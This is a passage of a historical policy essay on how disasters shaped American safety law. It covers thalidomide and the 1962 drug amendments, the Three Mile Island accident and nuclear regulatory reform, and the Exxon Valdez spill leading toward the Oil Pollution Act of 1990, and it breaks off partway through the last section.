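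## Thalidomide and the drug amendments of 1962

The evidence on new safety laws has to come from individual cases. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide, is an unusually informative case because its American licensee and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews drugs before they go on sale, learned of the suspected harm seven and a half months before most Americans did. This delay makes it possible to compare what Congress did while mainly specialists knew of the danger with what it did once the public knew.

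### Kefauver's stalled bill

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, opened hearings on the drug industry in his antitrust subcommittee in late 1959, mainly to make prescription drugs cheaper. The hearings also revealed how badly drug companies misled doctors about their products, which surprised even FDA officials. In April 1961 Kefauver introduced a bill to change drug patents and require companies to prove that their drugs worked. Existing law required them to show only that a drug was safe.

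Hardly anyone at the FDA expected Kefauver's bill to pass. In *Winton Rankin* (1974), a National Library of Medicine interview, the agency's former assistant commissioner summed up the early attitude as "Let's humor the gentleman and he'll go away eventually". Kefauver did not belong to the committees that normally handled drug law, and Rankin thought the bill tried to do too much. The FDA did recommend requiring proof that drugs worked, against the advice of some of its physicians, who doubted that a government agency could judge this.

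Theodore Ellenbogen, who drafted drug legislation for the FDA's parent department, insisted in the interview *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974) that the department had been considering such a rule before Kefauver proposed his bill. The proposals were ready by the spring of 1962 but lacked the votes to pass. The reporter Morton Mintz recalled in Nieman Reports that a few weeks before mid-July, Kefauver's opponents in the Senate gutted the bill at a meeting they had not told him about.

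### Kelsey's review and Merrell's "trials"

The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. The drug had been on sale in Europe since about 1957. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier, because her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy case. If the FDA raised no objection within sixty days, the company could start selling. A reviewer with doubts had to declare the application incomplete and say why, and the company could then resubmit it.

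In an FDA oral history, Kelsey recalled that she first objected to the quality of the evidence. Merrell had submitted about thirty doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than studies. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety, and then asked what the drug did in pregnancy. Researchers had recently found that several other drugs could harm fetuses or newborn babies. Merrell had studied only late pregnancy. It offered to put a warning on the label and kept pressing for approval before Christmas, the best season for selling sedatives. Kelsey did not expect the drug to cause missing limbs, and she described her objections as largely theoretical.

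Before 1962, a manufacturer could distribute an unapproved drug freely to qualified investigators if the label said it was for investigational use, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy. Merrell used this exemption for marketing, giving thalidomide away before it was approved. Its representatives told doctors that approval was close and that they need not bother much about keeping records.

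*US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the American distribution at 2.5 million tablets, which went to more than 1,200 doctors and about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant. The FDA found about seventeen affected births. It linked ten to Merrell's trials and the rest to thalidomide that families had obtained abroad. Kelsey thought the count was incomplete because doctors' records were poor, some parents wanted privacy, and nobody could count the miscarriages.

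Secrecy about the distribution may also have delayed the discovery of the cause. Kelsey described how a German researcher, H. Weicker, wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen an increase in these deformities. Only Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, had seen one. Weicker had the impression that thalidomide was on general sale in the United States, so he ruled it out as the cause because the increase was not nationwide.

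### From the German withdrawal to the *Washington Post*

Grünenthal, the German manufacturer, told Merrell on 29 November 1961 that it was withdrawing thalidomide because of suspected birth defects. Merrell telephoned Kelsey the next day. It stopped its American trials but did not withdraw its application, and in early December it sent a warning to the doctors named in that application. These 37 doctors were about three per cent of those who had the drug, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*. The FDA had no other names and assumed that Merrell had warned all the doctors.

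Merrell withdrew the application on 8 March 1962. Its letter mentioned a later mailing to everyone who had received the drug, which made the FDA suspect that the first warning had missed people. On 6 April Kelsey and a colleague visited Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had just spent six weeks investigating in Germany. Taussig showed them photographs and case histories. She had found more cases among the children of Grünenthal's employees, and none among the children of American servicemen in Germany, whose hospitals did not use the drug. Five days later the FDA asked Merrell for a full list of doctors. The list arrived on 25 April with more than a thousand names, and inspectors began visiting the doctors to collect the remaining tablets. The government did not warn the public until after the *Washington Post* ran its story in July.

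By then the danger had been reported publicly. In February *Time* published an article called "Sleeping Pill Nightmare", which gave the drug's American brand name. On 12 April the *New York Times* reported Taussig's findings on page 37. Taussig also spoke to the American College of Physicians and testified, with Kelsey in the audience, to a House committee that was considering stronger drug laws. Congress passed nothing in response. Kefauver's opponents in the Senate gutted his bill after most of this had happened, though they may not have read the articles or heard Taussig's testimony.

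Kefauver's staff did notice, and they now had a frightening story to go with a bill that was getting little attention. One of them told the *Post* about Kelsey's resistance to the drug. An editor there wanted an interviewer with "a capacity for outrage", so he gave the story to Mintz, who had never written about medicines. Mintz (2013) recalled interviewing Kelsey on Friday 13 July, and the story was on the front page that Sunday.

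In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls the article "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation". Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a review of the book by a former FDA employee, quotes this as part of Carpenter's wider argument that catastrophes do not produce American drug law by themselves. In his view, the FDA and its allies in Congress won new powers by shaping how the public understood each crisis. Kefauver's office behaved as policy entrepreneurs do, but it needed something to leak, and two and a half years of hearings on drug prices had not given it a story that held the public's attention.

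### How a mostly foreign harm moved Congress

*Time* had described a foreign disaster, while Mintz wrote about an American official who had prevented one at home. He opened by inviting readers to imagine "hundreds or indeed thousands of armless and legless children" in the United States. The story's placement on the front page with Kelsey's photograph probably also mattered, and there is no way to separate the effect of that prominence from the effect of presenting a heroine.

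Sherri Finkbine, who presented a children's television programme in Arizona, read about thalidomide the day after Mintz's article appeared. She was pregnant and had been taking a sedative that her husband had brought back from London. Her doctor confirmed that it was thalidomide and arranged an abortion. Finkbine telephoned a newspaper to warn other women, and the *Arizona Republic* put her case on its front page on 23 July without naming her. The hospital then cancelled the operation, her name became public, and reporters followed her until she obtained an abortion in Sweden. *Life* magazine's photographs of European children with missing limbs also shocked American readers, according to the Kingston Frontenac Public Library's description of *Wonder Drug*, Jennifer Vanderbes's 2023 book on the American victims.

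Finkbine's tablets came from Britain, so no American rule about approval or clinical trials would have protected her. Her case still helped the bill, because people could now connect the danger with a particular American, and other women had a reason to check their medicine cabinets.

On 31 July Kefauver wrote to four Democratic senators that tests on rabbits or guinea pigs would have exposed the danger, as the New Zealand Press Association's *Kefauver Alleges Inadequate Tests Of Thalidomide* reported. At a press conference the next day, President Kennedy called for more protection against "harmful or worthless drug products". Senator Hubert Humphrey held a hearing the same day, where the public learned of the 2.5 million tablets and the ten American births. Until then, thalidomide had looked like a near miss for the United States, with no American victims. A week later Kennedy gave Kelsey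 a medal.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously in August. The House approved the final text by 347 votes to none on 4 October (Voteview, *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 226*). Kennedy signed it on 10 October, less than three months after Mintz's article. A photograph in an FDA account of the law shows Kelsey among the people watching him sign.

Hardly anyone in government lost by supporting the bill, which helped it pass. The FDA could present thalidomide as a success and use it to ask for more power, which is easier than asking after a failure. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter said that Kelsey's refusal did more than any other event to build the agency's public reputation.

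Rankin had no doubt that thalidomide "got the whole law passed". But he thought that without Kefauver's hearings, Congress might have passed only a weaker bill in the late 1960s. If he was right, much of the law's content came from the senator's preparation, while public alarm determined when it passed. Rankin believed that the FDA could not have gone much further on its own, because a regulator has to wait for public support. The events of that spring are consistent with this view, although it is a convenient one for a regulator to hold.

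### What the law required and what Congress dropped

The Kefauver-Harris amendments, which carry the names of Kefauver and his House sponsor Oren Harris, changed drug regulation in several ways. The main ones, together with the trial regulations that the FDA issued in 1963, were:

- **Proof of efficacy.** A company had to provide substantial evidence, from well-controlled trials, that a new drug did what the company claimed.
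- **Control of trials.** Before testing a drug on people, a company had to send the FDA its chemical and animal data, its plan for the trials and the names of the doctors who would run them.
- **Consent.** Doctors had to obtain patients' consent before giving them an unapproved drug. Senator Jacob Javits of New York added this provision late, after the FDA's visits to Merrell's doctors had shown that many patients did not know the drug was experimental.
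- **Reporting of adverse effects.** Companies had to tell the FDA immediately about alarming side effects during trials. They also had to report problems after approval, as Global Health NOW notes.

Kefauver lost most of what he had wanted. Congress removed his patent provisions and nearly all the measures that would have increased price competition. One newspaper at the time ran the headline *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous* and went on to report that his plan to lower prices had failed. He also lost his proposal for federal licensing of drug manufacturers. The FDA's lawyer thought the government would never use a power to shut down a company, so the law instead let the agency act against drugs from inadequate factories. One small victory was a requirement that the generic name on a label be at least half as large as the brand name.

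Mintz thought the industry objected far more to the pricing proposals than to the safety ones. The public was worried about dangerous drugs rather than expensive ones, and the companies kept the old pricing system, which mattered most to them. The unanimous votes therefore make it look as if the alarm overcame the opposition more completely than it did.

### Whether the law fitted the accident

Critics of the efficacy rule fairly object that thalidomide's problem was its danger, and that a trial of whether patients slept better would not have revealed the birth defects. Rankin, who supported the law, agreed that the episode had nothing to do with efficacy. The FDA had kept the drug off the market using its existing safety powers.

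It had done so narrowly, however. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* points out that the FDA was still reviewing the thalidomide application when the news came from Germany. The agency might well have approved it. At a meeting in September 1961, someone had suggested releasing the drug with a statement that its safety in pregnancy was unknown. Approval depended on whether one reviewer kept finding deficiencies every sixty days. The amendments ended that system by requiring the FDA to actively approve a drug before it could be sold.

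The old law had also failed to keep thalidomide away from 20,000 patients. The FDA asked the Justice Department to prosecute Merrell, but the department declined, apparently in part because it considered the old rules on investigational drugs too vague. The amendments' provisions on trials dealt directly with the old law's failure. If they had been in force in 1961, the FDA would have had the doctors' names when the warning came from Germany, instead of waiting until late April for Merrell's list. The provisions did not work perfectly. Kelsey recalled that the FDA later found another drug, DMSO, widely distributed with too little control, and again learned the investigators' names afterwards.

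It is less certain that the new law would have led the FDA to reject thalidomide. The law let the government require animal tests, but the result would have depended on the species. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a 2026 article, says that the drug does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals, and calls the 1938 and 1962 laws examples of "crisis-driven regulatory panic". In his remark about rabbits, Kefauver assumed that the testers would have chosen a species in which the drug does cause birth defects. The drug researchers William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, whom the Cato Institute quotes, thought that the amendments would not have kept thalidomide off the market.

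The 1962 law's controls on trials show that Congress and the FDA had learned from the accident, while its efficacy rule was an older proposal that the accident helped to pass. Officials had discussed that rule for years, so "panic" describes it poorly.

The deaths that led to the previous major drug law were more closely related to its central provision. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in a poisonous solvent, and 105 patients died, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995). No law required the company to test the product for toxicity before selling it. A bill to replace the food and drug law of 1906 had been in Congress for years. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, says its supporters and opponents had settled most of their arguments by 1937, but Congress had stalled.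 After the deaths, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required evidence of safety before sale. Ellenbogen said this section came in "almost accidentally" because of the disaster. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, note that scholars now commonly say regulatory statutes follow tragedies. But these deaths did not automatically attract wide attention either. Asterisk's review, following Carpenter, says newspapers gave them limited coverage because most of the victims were Black, until a government report drew attention to the death of a white girl.

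### Peltzman's criticism

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had done more harm than good. He counted an average of 42 drugs a year with a new active ingredient between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, he also concluded that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the proportion of new drugs that did not work, and that it had raised drug prices by $50 million a year by weakening competition. He put the law's net cost, in sickness and deaths that the missing drugs could have prevented, at $300–400 million a year.

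The fall in new drugs is too large to dismiss, but comparing the years before and after 1962 cannot isolate the effect of the efficacy rule. The controls on trials took effect at almost the same time. The thalidomide disaster also probably made reviewers and companies more cautious, and would have done so even under the old law.

A later paper, *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, replies that Peltzman's unregulated market would not produce good evidence. Patients and doctors cannot easily tell whether a drug works, so a company that runs cheap, poor trials has an advantage over one that pays for good ones. The FDA acts as a referee by setting the standard in advance, although the paper accepts that too high a standard makes research more expensive. This is a good argument for some efficacy rule, but it does not show that the FDA set the right standard. Asterisk's reviewer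 concedes that the agency's reviews have delayed some treatments and made development needlessly expensive, but credits it with making randomised trials normal practice.

*The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 Cato Institute essay, described policymakers' reception of studies like Peltzman's as "exceedingly chilly". One likely reason is that the people harmed by an excessively strict rule are hard to see. Photographs showed the children thalidomide had injured, but nobody could identify a patient who died because a company had abandoned a useful drug. This changed in the 1980s, when people with AIDS and cancer organised to demand faster access to experimental treatments. Carpenter concludes that their criticism changed the FDA's behaviour far more than the economists' had.

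## Three Mile Island and the reform of nuclear safety

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 changed how the United States regulates nuclear power, though it probably injured nobody outside the plant. The public could see little of it, and a provost at a nearby university campus called it "an accident we cannot see or taste or smell". People learned about it from officials and reporters, whose accounts conflicted for five days.

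### A stuck valve and a small release

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so it has to stay covered with water. *The Need for Change* (1979), by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, gives the most detailed early account of how the plant's second reactor lost its water. Most people call this group the Kemeny Commission, after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny.

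Shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Without that water, the steam generators could not carry enough heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's own cooling water became hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened as designed to reduce the pressure, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and water and steam escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

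A control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators were watching the water level in a tank connected to the reactor. It was rising because pumps were adding water and the water already in the system was expanding as it heated up. Their training had taught them not to let the system fill completely, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Soon afterwards, steam began to form in the reactor and pushed more water into the tank. The operators took the further rise as a sign that the reactor had plenty of water. Meanwhile, more than 100 alarms were going off. A backup valve was closed at 6:22 a.m., but by 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water. The Kemeny Commission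 concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the flow.

Six months after the accident, the commission could cite only a rough estimate that between zero and a few tons of fuel had liquefied. Engineers who examined the reactor in the 1980s found that about half the core had melted. The main reforms were already under way by then, so the people who designed them did not know how bad the accident had been.

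Nearly all the radioactive iodine, which officials worried about most, stayed inside the plant. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, estimates that the two million people in the surrounding area received an average dose of about 1 millirem. A chest X-ray gives about 6, and natural radiation in the area gives 100 to 125 a year. The Kemeny Commission used one projection of 0.7 expected extra cancer deaths, in a population where about 325,000 people would eventually die of cancer anyway. The commission thought the main effect on health was severe but short-lived mental stress. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, also says that the accident caused no injuries or deaths.

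The financial damage was much larger. The commission estimated that the accident would cost $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the reactor, but the reactor never ran again.

### Five days of conflicting information

The plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, did not choose when the public found out about the accident. Its emergency plan required it to notify state authorities, and it began doing so at about 7 a.m. Its first call to the NRC's regional office went to an answering service, so the office learned of the accident only when staff arrived for work at 7:45. At about eight, the traffic reporter of a Harrisburg pop station heard that police and firefighters were mobilising. The station's news director telephoned the plant, and someone mistakenly put him through to the control room, where the man who answered said, "I can't talk now, we've got a problem."

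The station broadcast the story at 8:25, and the Associated Press sent it across the country at 9:06. The NRC told the White House at 9:15. At about the same time, a Boston radio station telephoned the mayor of Harrisburg to ask what he was doing about the nuclear emergency, which he had not heard about. This comes close to meeting Birkland's definition of a focusing event as one that officials and the public learn of simultaneously. State officials learned of the accident less than an hour and a half before the public did, and some other officials learned of it after the public.

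The company quickly lost the trust of officials and reporters. At his first press conference, Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, said everything was under control and no one had detected an increase in radiation nearby. A state engineer with him then told reporters that the company had detected radioactive iodine. That reading later proved to be wrong, but other radiation had escaped. The company's press office kept denying this until noon. By the afternoon, Scranton said the situation was "more complex than the company first led us to believe". A company vice-president admitted to Scranton that he had not told reporters about some of the releases because "it didn't come up".

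The NRC did little better. On Thursday, one of its inspectors told reporters that the danger was over for people living near the plant. That evening the agency received test results showing that the core was much more badly damaged than it had thought.

On Friday morning, an official at NRC headquarters calculated that a release from certain storage tanks could expose people on the ground to 1,200 millirems an hour. Within seconds, someone in the room reported a reading of exactly 1,200 from Three Mile Island. A helicopter had taken that reading 130 feet above the plant's vent, and the radiation had not come from those tanks. Senior officials did not know either fact and recommended an evacuation without checking. The county's emergency director warned residents over the radio that an order might be coming. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, then told Governor Richard Thornburgh that no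 evacuation was necessary, and later apologised for the mistake.

When Governor Thornburgh's staff suggested moving pregnant women and small children, Hendrie said he would get his own family out if his wife were pregnant, "because we don't know what is going to happen". Shortly after 12:30 p.m., Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave.

Far more people left than the governor had advised to go. According to an NRC memo citing a telephone survey, about 144,000 people left, or 39 per cent of those living within 15 miles. They travelled an average of 100 miles and stayed away for five days. NIRS, a group that opposes nuclear power, says up to 200,000 left and calculates that only about 3,400 would have done so if everyone had followed the governor's advice exactly. By the memo's figure, about forty times as many people left as the advice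 covered.

Over the weekend the NRC worried about a hydrogen bubble in the reactor. Hydrogen needs oxygen to explode, and the agency's consultants thought radiation was splitting water and releasing oxygen into the bubble. On Saturday evening the Associated Press reported, citing NRC sources, that the bubble could become explosive within days. The consultants were wrong, because the plentiful hydrogen was recombining with any oxygen that formed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, had told the NRC on Thursday night that no excess oxygen was forming, but the official leading the work on the bubble said he never received the message. Two of the agency's experts were still arguing about the bubble in an airport hangar on Sunday, minutes before President Carter landed to tour the plant.

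By late Sunday the NRC knew there was no danger of an explosion, but it did not tell the public or the governor that day. On Monday it said its earlier estimates had been "too conservative". One of its officials later explained that the agency had wanted "some wiggle room in order to preserve credibility".

Several hundred reporters came to the area, and the accident dominated the evening television news. On the first night Walter Cronkite of CBS called it "the first step in a nuclear nightmare". *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened in cinemas twelve days before the accident. In it, a character says that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. No one can measure how much the film added to the alarm, but to people who had seen it, Metropolitan Edison's denials seemed to fit its story of a company that hid the truth.

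The Kemeny Commission's task force on the public's right to information examined whether journalists had caused the confusion. Reporters had quoted more reassuring statements than alarming ones, and most of the 42 newspapers surveyed had covered the accident much as the news agencies and networks did. The commission therefore put much of the blame on official sources, who were often confused themselves, though it also found that many reporters did not understand what they were hearing. Anne Trunk, the commission member who lived near the plant, disagreed, saying that reliable sources had been available and that the network news had terrified her neighbours. Counting statements does not fully answer her objection, because a company's reassuring statement may not reassure anyone if officials have just contradicted the company.

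The commission found no systematic cover-up, but one member, Governor Bruce Babbitt of Arizona, pointed to evidence that technicians had understood within hours that the core was uncovered and had told their supervisors. Scranton did not learn this when he met company officials that afternoon. The public could know that there had been an accident, but not the most important fact about it, that the core had been uncovered, because that information had not left the plant.

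### Reform through the regulator and the industry

Carter appointed the commission two weeks after the accident, and it reported in October 1979. It found that operator error alone did not explain the accident. The operators had made mistakes, but the company had trained them poorly, the written procedures were confusing, and some important indicators were on the back of the control panel. The NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks and neglected small leaks, although a 1974 government study had shown that small leaks were much more likely and could be just as serious. According to that study's figures, the country had already run reactors long enough to expect an accident like this one.

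The commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. It also warned that more rules would not be enough, because companies had come to equate compliance with safety. Six members, one short of the seven needed, voted to stop new construction permits until Congress and the president had considered the findings. A second inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin for the NRC, also recommended a single administrator in January 1980. Carter kept five commissioners but gave their chairman more authority.

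The NRC turned the lessons into an action plan, NUREG-0660, in May 1980. In November it issued NUREG-0737, which set out what each plant had to do and by when. The agency could enforce these requirements under its existing powers, through orders and licence conditions. Many of the requirements addressed the causes of the accident. For example, plants had to improve their control-room instruments and operator training, and give operators a reliable indication of whether relief valves were open. According to the NRC, over the following years it also required plants to report significant events immediately, staffed an operations centre around the clock, and expanded a programme that Congress had authorised in 1977, before the accident, to station inspectors at each plant.

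Emergency planning changed more abruptly. Before the accident, the NRC licensed plants without requiring the state to have an evacuation plan. At Three Mile Island, the company had to plan to protect only people within two miles, and no community within five miles had an emergency plan. The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC had neglected emergency planning partly because it did not want to raise public concern about nuclear safety. In August 1980, the NRC adopted a rule requiring plans to protect people within about ten miles of a plant and to control contaminated food and water within about fifty miles.

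Congress contributed through the NRC Authorization Act of June 1980, a routine law authorising the agency's budget. The act required an adequate state, local or utility emergency plan for any new operating licence and raised the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000. These changes were useful, but the act was not a landmark statute like the drug amendments of 1962.

The industry made one of the most important changes itself. Within nine months of the accident, the utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experienced staff to evaluate plants and shares lessons among them. The utilities had a strong reason to watch one another because an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. The institute works mostly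 in private and keeps its evaluations of individual plants confidential.

One likely reason Congress passed no major statute is that the NRC did not need one. It already licensed every reactor and could order changes to any of them, whereas the FDA in 1962 had little control over how companies tested drugs on people. The politics were also less favourable. Birkland found that nuclear power was highly polarised before the accident, and a broad bill would have given each side a chance to fight over whether the country should have reactors at all. The NRC could use its existing powers to act on narrower questions without resolving that dispute.

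The NRC and the industry learned a good deal from the accident, but how much safer the plants became is harder to judge. The NRC says the changes significantly improved safety, but it is assessing its own work. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the Kemeny Commission, complained that the agency already imposed too many requirements without a sound technical basis or an analysis of their costs.

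### Public opinion and reactor orders

In a CBS News and *New York Times* poll in July 1977, 69 per cent of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants. In April 1979, just after the accident, 46 per cent did. The accident was probably the main cause of the drop, but the polls were almost two years apart, and support may have begun to fall before the accident.

Utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the accident in March 1979, though it is often blamed for the end of American reactor building. They ordered about 40 in 1973 and 28 in 1974, then only 13 in the next four years combined. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, while interest rates and construction costs were rising.

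The accident may still have helped to prevent a recovery. The new safety requirements made plants more expensive, and investors had seen a utility lose a nearly new reactor in one morning. There were no new orders for about three decades. But utilities did finish some of the reactors already under construction. The Kemeny Commission counted 72 operating reactors in 1979 and another 92 with construction permits, and by 1990 more than 110 were running.

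### The earlier malfunction at Davis-Besse

In September 1977, eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same type of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The water level in the tank rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, the same mistake operators later made at Three Mile Island. They closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor, which was running at only 9 per cent of full power, was not damaged. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated. An engineer at the company warned in an internal memo that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. A senior engineer urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. An engineer at another utility analysed the same problem and sent his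 findings to both the company and the NRC, also without result. The NRC described the event in a publication, but under the heading "valve malfunction" and without mentioning what the operators had done.

The two events were alike in the most important engineering respects but had very different consequences. After Davis-Besse, the people who could have acted knew enough to prevent the next accident but did not act in time. The NRC issued new instructions to plants within days of Three Mile Island, with the country watching. The comparison suggests that confidential knowledge is a weak substitute for public attention, even when the regulator has that knowledge.

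However, the events also differed in severity. Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor and cost its owners more than a billion dollars, while Davis-Besse cost very little. Even if the public had never found out, the loss of a reactor would probably have alarmed the NRC and every utility with a similar one. Three Mile Island also came second, when earlier warnings were already on file, which made the failure to act look worse. The plant was close to a state capital, and the accident followed a popular film on the subject. With only two cases, nobody can tell how much of the response was due to publicity and how much to the damage.

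Making information available would not necessarily have been enough, either. Metropolitan Edison had described problems at the Three Mile Island reactor in weekly press releases before the accident, but the local press did not pursue them. The NRC received large numbers of incident reports from plants but had no system for finding patterns in them. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticised this failing in 1978. Publicity after the accident gave investigators a reason to search the files, which brought the warnings about Davis-Besse to wide attention.

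A clear letter telling operators at the other plants to leave the emergency pumps running might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, without any public pressure. One NRC inspector had spent about five months trying to get his superiors to take up what the operators at Davis-Besse had done. He eventually went directly to two of the commissioners, who met him one week before the accident and thought his complaint deserved further investigation.

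## Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990

When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989, Congress had been trying and failing for fourteen years to pass a comprehensive law on who should pay for oil spills. Walter Jones, a North Carolina Democrat who chaired the House committee on merchant shipping, had introduced the latest bill only eight days earlier. In August 1990, Congress passed a much stronger version with no votes against it. The earlier bills are on record, so comparing them with the final law shows fairly clearly what the disaster changed.

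### Fourteen years of failed bills

Two spills led to the first federal rules. The tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled 29 million gallons of oil off Britain in 1967, and a well off Santa Barbara blew out in 1969. A 1970 law made shipowners pay to clean up spills, up to a limit, and created a small federal fund. Congress later added separate funds for oil from the Alaska pipeline, offshore ports and offshore wells, and many states passed their own laws.

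In 1975 the Ford administration proposed replacing this patchwork with a single system, including a fund to compensate people such as fishermen for their losses. Jones, an original sponsor of the bill that followed, recounted its history in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989). The House passed some version in five of the seven Congresses before 1989, and the Senate passed one twice, but the two chambers never agreed on a single version.

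According to Jones, the main obstacle was preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The original House bill barred people from suing under state law for damage the federal system covered. Supporters wanted a single set of rules so that companies could predict their liability and insure against it, but many states wanted to keep their stricter rules. In *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, the Washington lawyers Moorman and Stone counted 24 states with their own oil spill liability laws, 17 of which set no limit on what a spiller might owe. In 1986 the Senate passed a bill by George Mitchell of Maine that did not preempt state law, and Jones thought the two chambers were still "miles apart".

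The House passed the bill by 288 votes to 11 in September 1980, but by then Congress was more worried about another disaster, at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a buried chemical dump. Supporters attached the oil provisions to a hazardous waste bill, but negotiators removed them before that bill passed. The waste law became known as "Superfund", a nickname first used for the oil fund. The Reagan administration then opposed the oil bill until 1984.

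In 1986 Congress approved a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel to pay for the fund, but the tax would begin only if Congress passed a law putting the fund into operation. It later extended the deadline for that law to the end of 1990. By March 1989 Congress had a draft law but no agreement about the states.

### What the public saw

The *Exxon Valdez* struck Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound and lost about 10.9 million gallons of its 53-million-gallon cargo within six hours. The oil affected more than 1,100 miles of coastline, according to *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (2020), by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The spill was the largest in American waters up to that time. Seabirds and sea otters were among the most conspicuous victims. Many kinds of fish, birds and mammals recovered within two or three years, but according to the National Academies, oil was still present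 in parts of the sound 35 years later.

In *News and Social Cost*, Farrow and Larson (2012) counted 251 minutes of spill coverage on the three main networks' weekday evening news in 1989, spread over 57 days. On the heaviest night, the spill took up about 19 of the networks' combined 90 minutes. The total was twice what the networks had given the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, but less than a third of their coverage of the 1985 hijacking of TWA Flight 847.

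The Times Mirror Center's *Stories People Followed in Early May* (1989) reported that 52 per cent of Americans said they were following the spill very closely and 79 per cent had discussed it with friends, family or colleagues. Only three of the 42 stories the centre had asked about since 1986 had been followed more closely, and the nuclear accident at Chernobyl was not one of them. Fifteen per cent were closely following an ethics investigation of the Speaker of the House, the leading political story in Washington.

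Newspapers had a standard way of picturing oil spills before the Exxon Valdez ran aground. The historian Kathryn Morse traces it in *There Will Be Birds* (Morse, 2012) to a series of spills between 1967 and 1977, when photographs of oil-soaked birds and of volunteers washing them became common. A week after the Alaskan spill, the *New York Times* put a picture of an oiled bird wrapped in a blanket in the centre of its front page. Readers could understand such a picture without knowing anything about fisheries or tanker design. Morse cites research by Patrick Daley and Dan O'Neill, who found that animals in the coverage also stood in for the local people whose livelihoods were at risk.

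It was just as easy to find someone to blame. The ship was named after both its owner and the port it had just left. Six days after the grounding, the ABC newsreader Peter Jennings began a report with "the captain was drinking, the captain has been fired" in a clip used by the documentary producer Retro Report. The talk-show host David Letterman read a list of the captain's ten best excuses. A jury later acquitted the captain, Joseph Hazelwood, of operating the ship while intoxicated, but convicted him of negligently discharging oil.

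The historian Stephen Haycox told Retro Report that the hunt for a villain had obscured the company's responsibility. Exxon was still blamed, and Hakai Magazine's *30 Years of OPA90* describes how people soon blamed complacent companies and regulators. When the government approved the pipeline to Valdez in 1973, federal officials and the oil companies had said that safety would be a priority, a promise Alaskans could now hold against the industry. Within weeks of the spill, Alaska was pressing the industry to accept stricter safety rules, which the state legislature made law a little over a year later.

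### From the reef to the signing

Mitchell, who had become Senate majority leader in January, introduced his bill on 4 April 1989. Jones's committee took up the House bill on 21 June and again argued mostly about preemption. It voted 26 to 16 for Jones's proposal to override state liability laws and stop states from taxing oil to pay for damage that the federal fund covered. After three months of pictures from Alaska, the committee still supported preemption, the issue that had blocked the bill since the 1970s.

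Two days later a tanker ran aground off Rhode Island. Two more accidents followed within about 24 hours, in the Delaware River and in Galveston Bay, Texas. The largest of the three spilled 307,000 gallons, about 3 per cent of the Alaskan volume, but all were close to populated coasts. Moorman and Stone credit these accidents, as well as the *Exxon Valdez*, with the bill's eventual unanimous passage. House Democratic leaders had meanwhile decided to widen a compensation bill to cover spill prevention and response as well.

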